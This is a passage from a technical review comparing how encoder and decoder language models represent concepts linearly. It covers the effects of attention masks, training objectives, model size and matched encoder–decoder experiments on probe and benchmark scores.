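Without further training, repetition raised Mistral's score on part of MTEB from 45.9 to 55.1. Scores rose most on similarity tasks (57.0 to 72.4) and less on classification (58.2 to 64.1). Llama 2 7B got worse at search and at classifying pairs of texts, although the paper that reports these results describes the improvement as consistent across every category and model.

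Giving early tokens more context may not be the only reason repetition improves scores. The one-word summary prompt scored almost the same with a single copy of the text, and did better on classification (66.0). When Springer and colleagues trained Mistral further to produce text vectors and took the vector from the last token, repetition added only 0.7 points (64.0 to 64.7). Removing the causal mask before this training added less than 0.3 points. Repetition also roughly doubles the computation needed to process a text.

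Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, applied repetition to tasks that label individual words, such as finding names or words that signal an event. They trained seven decoders further on each task. All seven scored higher on average with repetition than with the mask removed, and higher than both RoBERTa and ModernBERT. Mistral averaged 83.8 with repetition and 83.3 with the mask removed, while RoBERTa averaged 78.5. Some of the differences between repetition and removing the mask are small compared with the variation between runs.

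The best results came from repeating the text two, four or eight times, depending on the model. A single repetition gives every word in the last copy access to the whole text, so the gains from further repetitions must have another cause. Kukić and colleagues suggest that extra copies give the model more computation per word. If so, part of the gain from the first repetition may also come from extra computation rather than from overcoming the mask's limits. Because the researchers trained the models as well as the classifiers, the scores don't show what was linearly separable before that training.

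### Changing the mask of a trained decoder

LLM2Vec removes the causal mask from a trained decoder and then adapts the model in two steps. The first masks some tokens and trains the model to predict each from the hidden state one position earlier, as the decoder did in its original training. The second is contrastive training, which makes two slightly different vectors of the same sentence more similar and vectors of different sentences less similar. Each step takes 1,000 updates, far fewer than researchers have used to convert matched pairs.

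BehnamGhader and colleagues tested how well linear classifiers on the last layer of the frozen models could divide sentences into phrases, find names and label parts of speech.

| Model | Phrases | Names | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 71.8 | 90.1 | 75.1 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 85.7 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, causal mask | 88.2 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, mask removed | 78.2 | 92.3 | 90.6 |
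| Llama 2 7B, mask removed and masked-word training | 91.6 | 97.2 | 92.6 |

Simply removing the mask made Llama worse, presumably because it had never learned to use later words. Mistral's performance fell much less, and its score for names rose. BehnamGhader and colleagues speculate that Mistral's original training included some bidirectional attention.

After masked-word training, all three models tested this way did better than with the causal mask, by 3 to 4 points on phrases and about 1 point on part of speech. This gain includes the effect of the extra training. The researchers also took the converted models' vectors from one token earlier, so the position changed as well as the mask.

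Llama beat both encoders despite its causal mask, whereas Holmes found the opposite for small decoders. Llama's lead is hard to interpret because it is much larger and has wider vectors. The classifiers may also have needed more training. They were trained on 12,000 sentences, less than one pass through the data, and BERT-large scored 75.1 on part of speech, compared with the 89.5% that Zhou and Srikumar reached on a different dataset.

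On the 15 MTEB tasks, just over half of the improvement from the full procedure came from contrastive training. The full procedure raised Llama 2 7B's score from 47.9 to 59.0, with the best pooling for each version. Contrastive training alone, with the causal mask in place, raised it to 53.6. The mask change and masked-word training together added the other 5.4 points.

Conversion can also damage information about earlier words. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* tested whether a probe could tell from a converted Sheared-Llama's vectors if the subject was animate. At the last word of the sentence, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.5% after masked-word training, but contrastive training restored it to 96.2%. The study may overstate some of the damage because it took each vector from the word's own position, while masked-word training predicts each masked word from the position before it.

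Later papers disagree about whether removing the causal mask is worthwhile. *Causal2Vec* (2025) argues that many decoders do not benefit. It keeps the mask and places a summary vector from a small encoder before the text, so that even the first word can draw on information about the rest. *Learn Before Represent* (2026) trained a decoder to compress information into a few special tokens, and then also got better results with causal attention in an experiment on text vectors for specialised fields. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), however, reports a substantial improvement from bidirectional attention in models that search for documents.

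How the models use early positions may explain part of this disagreement. The Nemotron models compare texts token by token, so an early token's vector directly affects the result even if it lacks later context. A causal decoder can compress a text only into tokens that come after it, and those tokens can attend to the whole text.

### How much the mask can explain

The mask fully explains why a decoder fails when the relevant words come after the vector's position. It probably also explains part of the encoders' lead in Holmes and part of the instability of decoders' word vectors there, but not the decoders' mistakes on "the".

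The mask seems to have little effect on how well a linear classifier detects concepts that belong to a whole text. In *Pooling And Attention*, Tang and Yang (2024) trained versions of Mistral 7B on the same data with different masks and pooling methods. Bidirectional attention with a trained pooling layer did better than a causal mask with last-token pooling on similarity and search, but not significantly better on classification or clustering. In the LLM2Vec experiments, converting the model before training it on labelled pairs raised classification scores by only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

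Clustering scores improved by 3 to 5 points in those experiments, but the causal models there used a weighted average of the token vectors. Springer and colleagues trained a causal Mistral on similar data and used the last token's vector instead. It scored 45.8 on clustering, about the same as the converted Mistral's 45.5, so the choice of vector may explain most of that gain.

The mask also explains little of the gap on word senses. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, BERT-large scored 66.4% on the Word-in-Context task and Sheared-Llama scored 53.6%, using a linear classifier with cosine similarity as its input. Removing the mask and training on masked words raised Sheared-Llama's score only to 55.0%, while adding contrastive training with labelled pairs raised it to 64.3%. However, the test had only 280 pairs, and contrastive training might have helped less with the causal mask in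 place.

The attention mask doesn't explain several other differences, including the gap between two encoders, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, on references to protected groups and the gap between CodeT5's encoder and decoder on variable scope. The causal mask alone also doesn't explain the high anisotropy of decoders, because Sheared-Llama's vectors became more similar to one another in every layer after its conversion to bidirectional attention.

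## How the training objective shapes linear structure

During training, encoders and decoders use the same formula to turn a hidden state into word probabilities. This formula favours linear representations of concepts in the last layer of both, so it can't by itself explain why one design would separate concepts better than the other. But the designs differ in which word each hidden state is used to predict, and this affects how much information about the current word remains in the late layers.

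### From word probabilities to directions

Let f(x) be the final vector a model computes for a context x, and let g(y) be a learned vector for each word y in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these vectors into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels when we divide the probabilities of two words:

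ln [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀))

The left side is the log-odds of y₁ against y₀. If the model learns the right log-odds, they determine how far f(x) lies along the difference between the two word vectors.

Suppose a vocabulary contains "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (0, 2) and their French equivalents "roi" at (2, 1) and "reine" at (2, 3). The difference between the female and the male word is (0, 2) in both languages, so for a context vector (a, b), the log-odds of the female word over the male word are 2b. The line b = 0 therefore separates contexts that favour the female words (b > 0) from those that favour the male words (b < 0).

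The softmax formula guarantees such a boundary for any single pair of words, whatever the model has learned. A concept has one direction only if the differences between the two words in each of many pairs are parallel. If "reine" were at (4, 1) instead, its difference from "roi" would be (2, 0), and gender would have one direction in English and another in French. A theory of linear concepts therefore has to explain why the differences are parallel.

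### Detecting a concept and changing it

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept's direction as the difference shared by its word pairs. They assume that each concept has two values, that the output word reveals which value applies, and that some concepts, such as gender and language, can vary independently. They prove that if such a direction exists, it works as a linear probe on contexts, as (0, 2) does in the example.

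Changing one concept without affecting others can require a direction other than that concept's difference vector. For example, if the context "Long live the" has the vector (−1.25, −0.5), the model gives "king" 70%, "queen" 26% and the two French words just under 5% together. Adding (0, 1), half of the gender difference, makes "queen" more likely than "king", but it also raises the French share to 12%, because the added vector has a dot product of 1 with the language difference, (2, 1). Adding (−0.5, 1) swaps the probabilities of "king" and "queen" without changing the French share, because this vector is perpendicular to (2, 1).

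Park and colleagues connect the two directions with a "causal inner product", uᵀMv, which replaces the ordinary dot product and makes independently variable concepts perpendicular. Multiplying the detecting direction by M gives the direction that changes only that concept. They estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. In the example, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.25). Its inverse maps (0, 2) to (−1, 2), which is parallel to (−0.5, 1), the vector that left the French share unchanged.

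The estimate also assumes that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on another concept that can vary independently. There must also be enough such concepts to span the whole space. Even then, one number per dimension remains undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 without claiming a principled reason.

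A new inner product is needed because training doesn't determine the ordinary one. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the word vectors and a matching one to the context vectors can change the angles between directions without changing the model's output. The same is true of queries and keys in attention.

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a decoder, and 27 concepts such as gender, plural and English versus French. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within word pairs lined up much better than those within random pairs. The French-to-Spanish direction, computed from words alone, also separated random passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias. Adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

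Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product, but this is weaker evidence, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In this model's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to the paper in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The objection doesn't apply to the Wikipedia result, which doesn't depend on the angles between concepts.

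### Why word pairs share a direction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain why the differences line up. In its model of language, each word corresponds to one combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to royalty but leaves its gender open. The probability of each next word depends only on the concepts the context settles.

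The first argument uses log-odds. Suppose that in any given context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word against the male word are the same for every pair. The vector differences between the words in each pair then all have the same dot product with that context's vector. Since this holds for every such context, the differences have the same projection onto the span of the context vectors, so they are parallel within that span.

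This condition holds if the concepts are independent, but it is too strict for real text. A passage about nursing probably makes female words more likely than a passage about mining does, even if neither mentions anyone's gender.

The second argument concerns gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to lower its loss. A context that settles gender should give almost no probability to words of the other gender. Suppose the vector for "female" contexts is (1, 1) and the vector for "male" contexts is (−1, 1), and let (a, b) be the difference between a female word and its male partner. In a simplified version of the training problem, the loss for this pair is

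e^−(a+b) + e^−(a−b)

The loss falls as a grows, and for any given a it is lowest when b is 0. Training therefore increases a without limit and moves b towards 0. If one word pair starts at (0, 1) and another at (0, −1), their differences initially point in opposite directions, but both end up pointing along (1, 0). This result doesn't require assuming equal log-odds, because the two context vectors are the same for each pair.

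Jiang and colleagues prove this for one concept with the context vectors held fixed. They also prove that if training adjusts the context vectors too, the differences between contexts align with the differences between words, assuming the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Both proofs cover only part of the next-word prediction problem, although Jiang and colleagues argue that this part largely determines the directions.

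In simulations with three to seven concepts, models trained on the whole prediction problem had an average cosine of at least 0.97 between difference vectors for the same concept, for both words and contexts. In LLaMA-2, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was most similar to the word differences for French–Spanish and related language pairs. These cosines were much lower than in the simulations, so the theory describes a tendency that real models follow only partly.

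Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure does not depend on the architecture. Their theory gives every context its own freely adjustable vector instead of computing it with a network, so an attention mask plays no role. In their simulations, they hid randomly chosen concepts and trained the model to predict the complete combination, which is closer to filling in masked words than to reading from left to right. But a real network has to compute its context vectors, and the theory doesn't show whether some architectures make this easier than others.

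### The same formula at masked positions

Masked language modelling has the same mathematical form. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, write the probability that the hidden word at position i is y as a softmax over hᵢ·e_y, where hᵢ is the encoder's final vector at the placeholder and e_y is the vector for word y. With f(x) = hᵢ and g(y) = e_y, the log-odds formula above applies unchanged, so the same reasoning predicts linear concepts in both designs.

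The formula omits a small nonlinear layer that BERT and RoBERTa apply to the final hidden state before the softmax. Strictly, the theory applies to the output of that layer, but researchers usually probe its input.

The theory also applies to different concepts in the two designs. When a decoder processes "The dogs", its final vector has to make "are" more likely than "is". The plurality of the current noun affects these odds, so the theory gives a reason for it to be represented linearly, but gives none for properties that hardly affect the next word. When an encoder processes "The (placeholder) are hungry", its final vector at the placeholder has to make "dogs" more likely than "dog", so the relevant concept is the plurality of the hidden word.

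Most probes on encoders read the vectors of unmasked words, which masked language modelling hardly trains directly. The theory that linear structure comes from predicting words through a softmax therefore applies least to these vectors. Yet linear probes read inflection from them very accurately in BERT. Softmax prediction can't be the whole reason for linear structure, unless training at the masked positions indirectly shapes the other vectors too.

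*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes a more general theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. This supports the idea that what a model learns to predict matters more than how it computes the prediction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that BERT and GPT represent concepts alike, because they predict different words from different contexts.

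### Why the middle layers are a problem for the theory

The softmax acts only on the last layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address the intermediate layers. But the clearest linear structure often appears in the middle of the network. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, probes and edits for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. The same is true of political perspective. In a study of six properties, including truthfulness and refusal, probes and edits worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the network. Several of the clearest nonlinear representations, such as a spiral for numbers, come from the last layer, where the theory predicts linear ones.

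The scientific topics that Saglam and colleagues studied are an exception, since they were most separable near the end of the network, as the theory would predict.

One possible reason for linear structure in the middle layers is that it lets later layers retrieve concepts with little computation. Each layer starts by multiplying its input vectors by matrices, so it can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step. This incentive would be the same in encoders and decoders. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative. They also mention Skean and colleagues (2025), who use information theory, geometry and stability to explain why intermediate layers often provide better representations than the last. That work addresses the general quality of the vectors and doesn't settle why concepts should be linear there.

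In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) show that inner layers can at least hold linear grammatical structure. They construct a causal transformer for artificial languages in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases, up to a fixed depth. Each level of the grammar has its own linear subspace in the hidden states, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the grammar's depth. They set the weights by hand, and attention depends only on position, so the result shows what a transformer can represent, but not what training produces or whether an encoder would represent the grammar better.

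### What happens to a word from layer to layer

The clearest evidence that the objective matters comes from *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019), which trained three small transformers on the same data, with the same number of layers and starting weights. One predicted the next word, one predicted masked words, and the third was the encoder of a model that translated into German or French.

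One study measured how much information a hidden state contains about the word at its own position. It sorted hidden states from 5 million occurrences of common words into 10,000 clusters, then estimated the mutual information between cluster and word, which is high if the cluster usually identifies the word.

| Objective | Attention | Information about the current word |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Causal | Falls steadily with depth |
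| Predict masked words | Bidirectional | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |
| Translate | Bidirectional | Falls slightly with depth |

The decline in the next-word model fits the explanation for why decoders' last layers do poorly in word-level probes. The masked-word model first mixes in context, then reconstructs the word in its top layers because it has to predict the word at that position. In the translation model, the exact source word remains useful because the decoder reads the encoder's output.

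Voita and colleagues found a similar pattern for grammar. They labelled each word with what it combines with on either side. In "The chef cooked rice", for example, "cooked" needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. In the next-word model, information about the left side increased and then declined, while information about the right side grew. In the masked-word model, the importance of the whole label declined in the higher layers. A probe on the last layer may therefore miss grammatical information in either kind of model.

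The decoder differs from the other two models in both its attention mask and its objective, so the experiment can't show which of them makes it discard the current word. The masked-word model and the translation encoder both use bidirectional attention, so the difference between their layer profiles shows that the objective can change the profile even when the attention mask stays the same. This difference may also help explain why the encoder halves of encoder-decoder models do well on properties of single words.

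Voita and colleagues suggest that this is why masked language modelling works better than next-word prediction for models that people later adapt to other tasks. In their view, a decoder represents neither the current word nor the future well, because it discards information about the current word and has no access to later ones. This is plausible for the last layer of small models, but it underestimates decoders in general. Clusters mostly reflect the directions in which hidden states vary most, while a linear probe can also use directions with little variance. Using linear probes, Li and Subramani could recover inflection at nearly every depth of much larger decoders.

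The recovery at the top of the masked-word model also conflicts with their results and with the manifold capacities for BERT, which both suggest that word identity becomes harder to read in deeper layers. The studies used different measures and models, so it is unclear whether encoders generally show this recovery. Repeating Voita and colleagues' experiment with linear probes and larger models would help settle this.

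### Dimensions that only the mask token uses

Meng and colleagues argue that masked language modelling also leaves fewer dimensions for real words, because the model reserves some for the [MASK] placeholder, which ordinary text never contains.

They tested this in the smaller RoBERTa by measuring effective rank, the number of dimensions needed to account for 90% of the variation in the hidden states. On 5 million tokens of text, the effective rank was higher when 15% of the tokens were masked than when none were. The gap appeared in almost every layer and was larger in the deeper ones. It also appeared with BERT's original masking procedure.

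All placeholders enter the network with the same word vector and differ only in position. By the last layer, their vectors must spread over many dimensions to support predictions of many different words. Meng and colleagues prove that repeated self-attention could not produce this spread if the placeholder vectors stayed within the space that real words occupy. The proof ignores the other parts of each layer, including the residual connections that carry a layer's input forward, so their measurements are stronger evidence that real models have this problem.

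To fix this, Meng and colleagues removed the placeholders for masked words from the encoder's input and had a small additional network predict the missing words from the encoder's output. This closed the gap in effective rank. After further training on each of the eight tasks in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, the new model averaged 86.1, compared with 85.2 for a RoBERTa they trained on the same data. Adding the small network without removing the placeholders gave 85.1, so the extra network alone doesn't explain the improvement. Replacing the placeholders with random words also gave 85.1, which they attribute to the random words damaging the context.

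Like other scores from fine-tuned models, these don't measure linear separability. A linear classifier needs only one direction to separate a yes-or-no concept, and a model with a few unused dimensions still has hundreds left. Outlier dimensions can also dominate effective rank without affecting a probe. The unused dimensions would matter more if a model had to store many concepts with little interference. Decoders avoid this problem because they have no mask token, but nobody has shown that this makes their concepts easier to separate. Fitting linear probes to frozen copies of RoBERTa and the modified encoder would be a direct test, since the two have the same mask and nearly the same objective.

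### Words that occur together

The training text can also affect linear structure, whatever the objective. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues from 2025 on relations such as the one between a country and its capital. The researchers tested whether a single linear map could turn the subject's hidden state in a middle layer into the object's hidden state in the last layer:

h_object = W h_subject + b

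If this works, the same W and b take "France" to "Paris" and "Japan" to "Tokyo". In two decoders, such maps tended to exist only for relations whose words often occurred together in the training data, as the first section illustrated with the contrast between capitals and chief executives. Poor learning of the facts doesn't seem to explain the failures, because an earlier study had found the same contrast in a model that had learned both relations well.

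The frequency of word pairs is a property of the training text, so it could affect both encoders and decoders. If it does, two models with the same architecture could represent different relations linearly because one was trained on more news about companies. An encoder and a decoder trained on different text could differ for the same reason, and a researcher might wrongly attribute the difference to the attention mask.

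Lee and colleagues note that it is unknown whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear structure or only accompanies it. The relation maps are also a more demanding test than separability, because they must predict a whole vector instead of a label. A researcher could test whether the pattern extends to encoders by fitting the same maps in an encoder with public training data and comparing relations that the model predicts equally accurately but whose words occur together at different rates.

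## Separating architecture from size, data and training

Typical encoders and decoders differ in size, training data and age as well as in attention mask and training objective. When researchers trained both kinds of model on the same data at the same size, the encoders, which used masked-word training and bidirectional attention, were clearly better than the decoders at judging how two sentences relate, but differed little from them at recognising sentiment or names. These results come from fine-tuned models, so they are only indirect evidence about linear separability.

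### What usually differs besides architecture

*Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) applied linear probes to five encoders and five decoders to predict 58 properties of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone. The largest encoder has 570 million parameters and the smallest decoder has 14 billion, about 25 times as many. All the encoders have 1,024 dimensions, while the decoders have between 2,880 and 5,376.

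In both encoders and decoders, frequency was easiest to read in earlier layers than concreteness or emotional tone. The encoders resembled one another in how these properties were spread over the layers, and so did the decoders. Tikhomirova and Wulff treat this as a difference between architectures, but every decoder in the study is also much larger and wider than every encoder, so size could have produced the same two groups.

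Width is a particular problem here because each probe had only about 3,200 training words, fewer than the number of dimensions in four of the five decoders. The main score was selectivity, the share of variation the probe predicts with real labels minus the share it predicts with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, meaning the probes did worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting a negative score raises selectivity, so selectivity can partly reward a probe for overfitting the shuffled labels. The choice of score also affected which layers came out best. The last fifth of the encoders' layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity but 30% by the real-label score alone.

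The table lists the differences that most often accompany a comparison of architectures today.

| Difference | Usual situation | Likely effect on probe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The decoder is larger | Raises the decoder's score |
| Width | The decoder is wider | Raises it if the extra dimensions hold useful detail, lowers it if the probe has too few examples |
| Tokens seen in training | The decoder has seen more | Raises the decoder's score, especially for rare facts |
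| Content of the data | Varies | Helps whichever model has seen more text about the concept |
| Age of the recipe | The encoder is older | Lowers the encoder's score |
| Instruction tuning | Only the decoder has had it | Can go either way |

The entries on size and instruction tuning are based on the Holmes results, where larger models won more often and instruction tuning had mixed effects. Most of the differences listed favour the decoder. A decoder's narrow lead over BERT is therefore weak evidence for the decoder design, and a tie may mean that an encoder with similar size, data and training would have won.

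Some studies also test encoders and decoders differently. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) covers 12 encoders trained mostly on masked words and four small decoders. It evaluates the decoders only on multiple-choice questions, on the grounds that left-to-right attention rules out a symmetric encoding of text pairs.

### The Ettin pairs

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained the Ettin models to remove these differences. Ettin has an encoder and a decoder at each of six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers, width, vocabulary and training data, which includes a small share of instructions. They differ only in the attention mask and the training objective. The researchers trained most pairs on 2 trillion tokens, but they ran short of computing time and trained the 1-billion-parameter pair on a third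 as many.

The decoder learns from more predictions than the encoder, even though both train on the same number of tokens. The decoder predicts every token, while the encoder predicts 30% of them, falling to 15% in the last phase. That comes to about 2 trillion predictions for the decoder and 0.6 trillion for the encoder.

The main classification test was MNLI, in which a model must decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "Someone prepared food" follows from "The chef cooked rice". The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning. The last two columns are for models that Weller and colleagues trained further on the opposite objective.

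| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder converted to encoder | Encoder converted to decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 400 million | 91.3% | 88.2% | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| 1 billion | 91.8% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 90.5% |

The encoder leads by 3.6, 3.1 and 1.9 points. MNLI has almost 10,000 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points and the leads are unlikely to be due to chance. The lead seems to shrink with size, but the largest pair had less training, and the lead was also only 1.9 points at 17 million parameters.

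A difference in size can easily hide a lead like this. The 400-million-parameter encoder beats the 1-billion-parameter decoder, and the 150-million-parameter encoder beats the 400-million-parameter decoder. But the 1-billion-parameter decoder beats the 150-million-parameter encoder, and the two smallest encoders each lose to the decoder one size larger. From 150 million to 1 billion parameters, the encoder's advantage outweighs a 2.6-fold increase in parameters but not a 7-fold one. The comparison of BERT-large with gpt-oss-20b involved a 60-fold difference.

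Comparing an older encoder with a newer decoder can make the decoder look better even when a matched encoder would beat it. In Weller and colleagues' tables, the Ettin encoder scores 3.1 points above the matched decoder on MNLI, but BERT-large, which is similar in size, scores 86.3%, 1.9 points below the same decoder. BERT-large has only slightly fewer parameters than the Ettin encoder, so the 5-point difference between the two encoders comes mostly from newer data and training methods.

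The encoders led by about 2 points in search, and the decoders led by 3 to 8 points in their average score on text-generation tasks. Weller and colleagues also tested the models, without any fine-tuning, on WinoGender, which checks whether a model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. At 400 million parameters, the encoder scored 70.3% and the decoder 55.3%, where guessing gives about 50%. The encoder's advantage therefore doesn't always come from fine-tuning. But the test uses the models' word predictions, so a probe on their hidden states could give a different result.

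### Training on the opposite objective

Weller and colleagues converted each finished model by training it on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens, or about a third as many for the largest models. They removed the causal mask from the decoders and trained them to predict each masked word from the position before it, as in LLM2Vec. They added a causal mask to the encoders and trained them to predict the next word.

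Conversion gave the decoders almost no benefit on MNLI, where their scores changed by +0.2, −0.6 and −0.9 points at the three sizes in the table. The encoders lost between 1.3 and 2.4 points when converted, but they still outscored the original decoders at all six sizes. They also outscored the converted decoders. At 150 million parameters, the converted encoder, which finished training on next-word prediction, scored 86.8%, and the converted decoder, which finished on masked words, scored 85.8%.

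The first 2 trillion tokens thus seem to have mattered more than the last 50 billion. If each model kept its latest mask during fine-tuning, the result would also be strong evidence about the mask, because a causal model would have outscored a bidirectional one. But the paper doesn't appear to specify the mask or the pooling that the decoders used on MNLI.

Weller and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude that continued training cannot make up for starting with the wrong objective. Their continued training used only 50 billion tokens, 2.5% of the original training. Conversion also worked much better for search, where it closed 65% to 93% of the gap at the three larger sizes.

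### Masked and causal pretraining with the same final mask

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, made a similar comparison with less data but more runs. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. The standard run used 100 billion tokens. Models of the same size had the same architecture and saw the same texts in the same order. Some learned to predict masked words with bidirectional attention, some learned to predict the next word with a causal mask, and some did one after the other. The researchers then fine-tuned every model with bidirectional attention, five times per task.

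The table compares purely causal training with masked training at a 40% masking ratio. Scores are accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 averaged over three datasets for the others.

| Task | 210M masked | 210M causal | 610M masked | 610M causal | 1B masked | 1B causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 78.7 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 75.5 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 90.4 | 90.0 | 91.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
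| Finding names | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 49.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 44.5 |

Masked training has a large advantage on the two tasks that require relating one piece of text to another. Its advantage is at most 0.4 points for sentiment, and it has none for names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues describe the causal model's lead on names at 610 million parameters as substantial, but the lead depends on the masking ratio. With 20% masking, the masked model scored 92.8, slightly higher than the causal model.

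Most of the concepts that researchers probe, such as sentiment, topic or part of speech, are properties of a single text or word. MNLI, the standard test for comparing encoders with decoders, tests the relation between two sentences, so it probably exaggerates how much the architectures differ on such concepts.

The causal models got worse on MNLI between 610 million and 1 billion parameters, while Ettin's decoders improved with size. The fine-tuning may explain this difference. In at most 1,000 steps of 32 examples, the causal models had to learn both the task and how to use later words, which their mask had previously hidden. In the LLM2Vec experiments, removing Llama 2's causal mask without retraining made its frozen vectors less useful for a linear classifier. Part of the MNLI gap may therefore come from changing the mask.

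However, changing the attention mask can also improve performance. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes fine-tuning the decoders Gemma 2 2B and 9B on GLUE, which includes MNLI, with either a causal or a bidirectional mask. The bidirectional mask gave a higher average score, although the models had previously been trained only with a causal mask. For each model size, both versions started from the same weights, so this comparison isolates the effect of the fine-tuning mask better than Ettin does.

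The amount of training can also determine which objective appears better, even when the models are matched. After 5,000 steps, or about 12 billion tokens, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' causal model scored 66.8% on MNLI, compared with 56.9% for the masked model. After 40,000 steps, the masked model led by 81.8% to 75.3%.

### Why conversion worked in one study and not in the other

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained finished models for another 22,000 steps on masked words. The causal model's MNLI score rose from 75.5% to 84.0%, while the score of the model trained only on masked words rose only from 82.6% to 83.3%. Within a fixed training budget, spending the first quarter of the steps on next-word prediction and the rest on masked words gave 83.8%, compared with 82.6% for masked words alone. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* extends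 the idea to finished ModernBERT encoders in French and English, which are trained on next-word prediction before a final phase on masked words.

These results seem to contradict Ettin, where the converted decoders still performed much worse than the encoders. Weller and colleagues think the difference comes from the amount of data. A model trained on next-word prediction learns from every token, so it improves faster when training is short, but this advantage fades over trillions of tokens. The learning curves in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study support this.

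The experiments also differed in the relative length of conversion, which used about 50 billion tokens in both studies but was half as long as the original training for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' model and 2.5% as long for Ettin's. The masking ratios were 40% and 15%, so the first model was trained to predict about 21 billion masked words and the second about 7.5 billion. If the change of mask had lowered the causal model's first score, conversion also had more lost performance to recover. In practice, this may mean that conversion works when it makes up a large part of the total training, but neither study tested a long conversion of a decoder that had already been trained on trillions of tokens.

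### Varying the mask and the objective separately

All the pairs so far combine a bidirectional attention mask with masked-word prediction or a causal mask with next-word prediction. To separate the effects of the mask and the training objective, researchers also need the opposite combinations.

A model with a causal mask can easily be trained to fill in masked words, but it is at a disadvantage because it can't use the words that come after the gap. If "party" is missing from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", the model has to predict it without access to "last week". *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) compares one-way and two-way attention in models trained on masked words. The two-way models were substantially better at filling in a single missing word, and two-way attention mattered more for this task than for predicting the next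 word.

A causal model can still learn from both sides of a gap if the training text is rearranged. *CM3* (2022) moves the missing words to the end of the document, so the model processes the text around the gap before filling it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) applies a related method to the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A > B" cannot complete the same fact starting from B. Training a decoder on a masked copy of each fact followed by the full version fixed this failure, as did ordinary masked-word training with bidirectional attention. The decoder kept its causal mask, so in this case the failure came from how it was trained.

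Combining bidirectional attention with next-word prediction is harder, because without a mask each position would have access to the word it is supposed to predict. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by running an encoder on only the text so far and letting all of those words attend to one another. The encoder must recompute its vectors whenever a word is added, which takes a lot of computation. The encoder did better than decoders on addition, learning from examples in the prompt and language modelling.

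A compromise that requires less compute is to allow bidirectional attention only within the first part of a text and have the model predict the rest. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) reports that, without fine-tuning, such models scored slightly below purely causal ones, by no more than a percentage point. Changing the attention mask therefore had little effect on these scores when the objective was nearly the same.

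| | Predict masked words | Predict the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional mask | Ettin encoders and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' masked models: fine-tuned scores. Linear probes: empty | Ewer and colleagues' encoders: task scores. Models with a bidirectional first part: scores without fine-tuning. Linear probes: empty |
| Causal mask | One-way models in *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*: scores for filling in words. Linear probes: empty | Ettin decoders and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' causal models: fine-tuned scores. Linear probes: empty |

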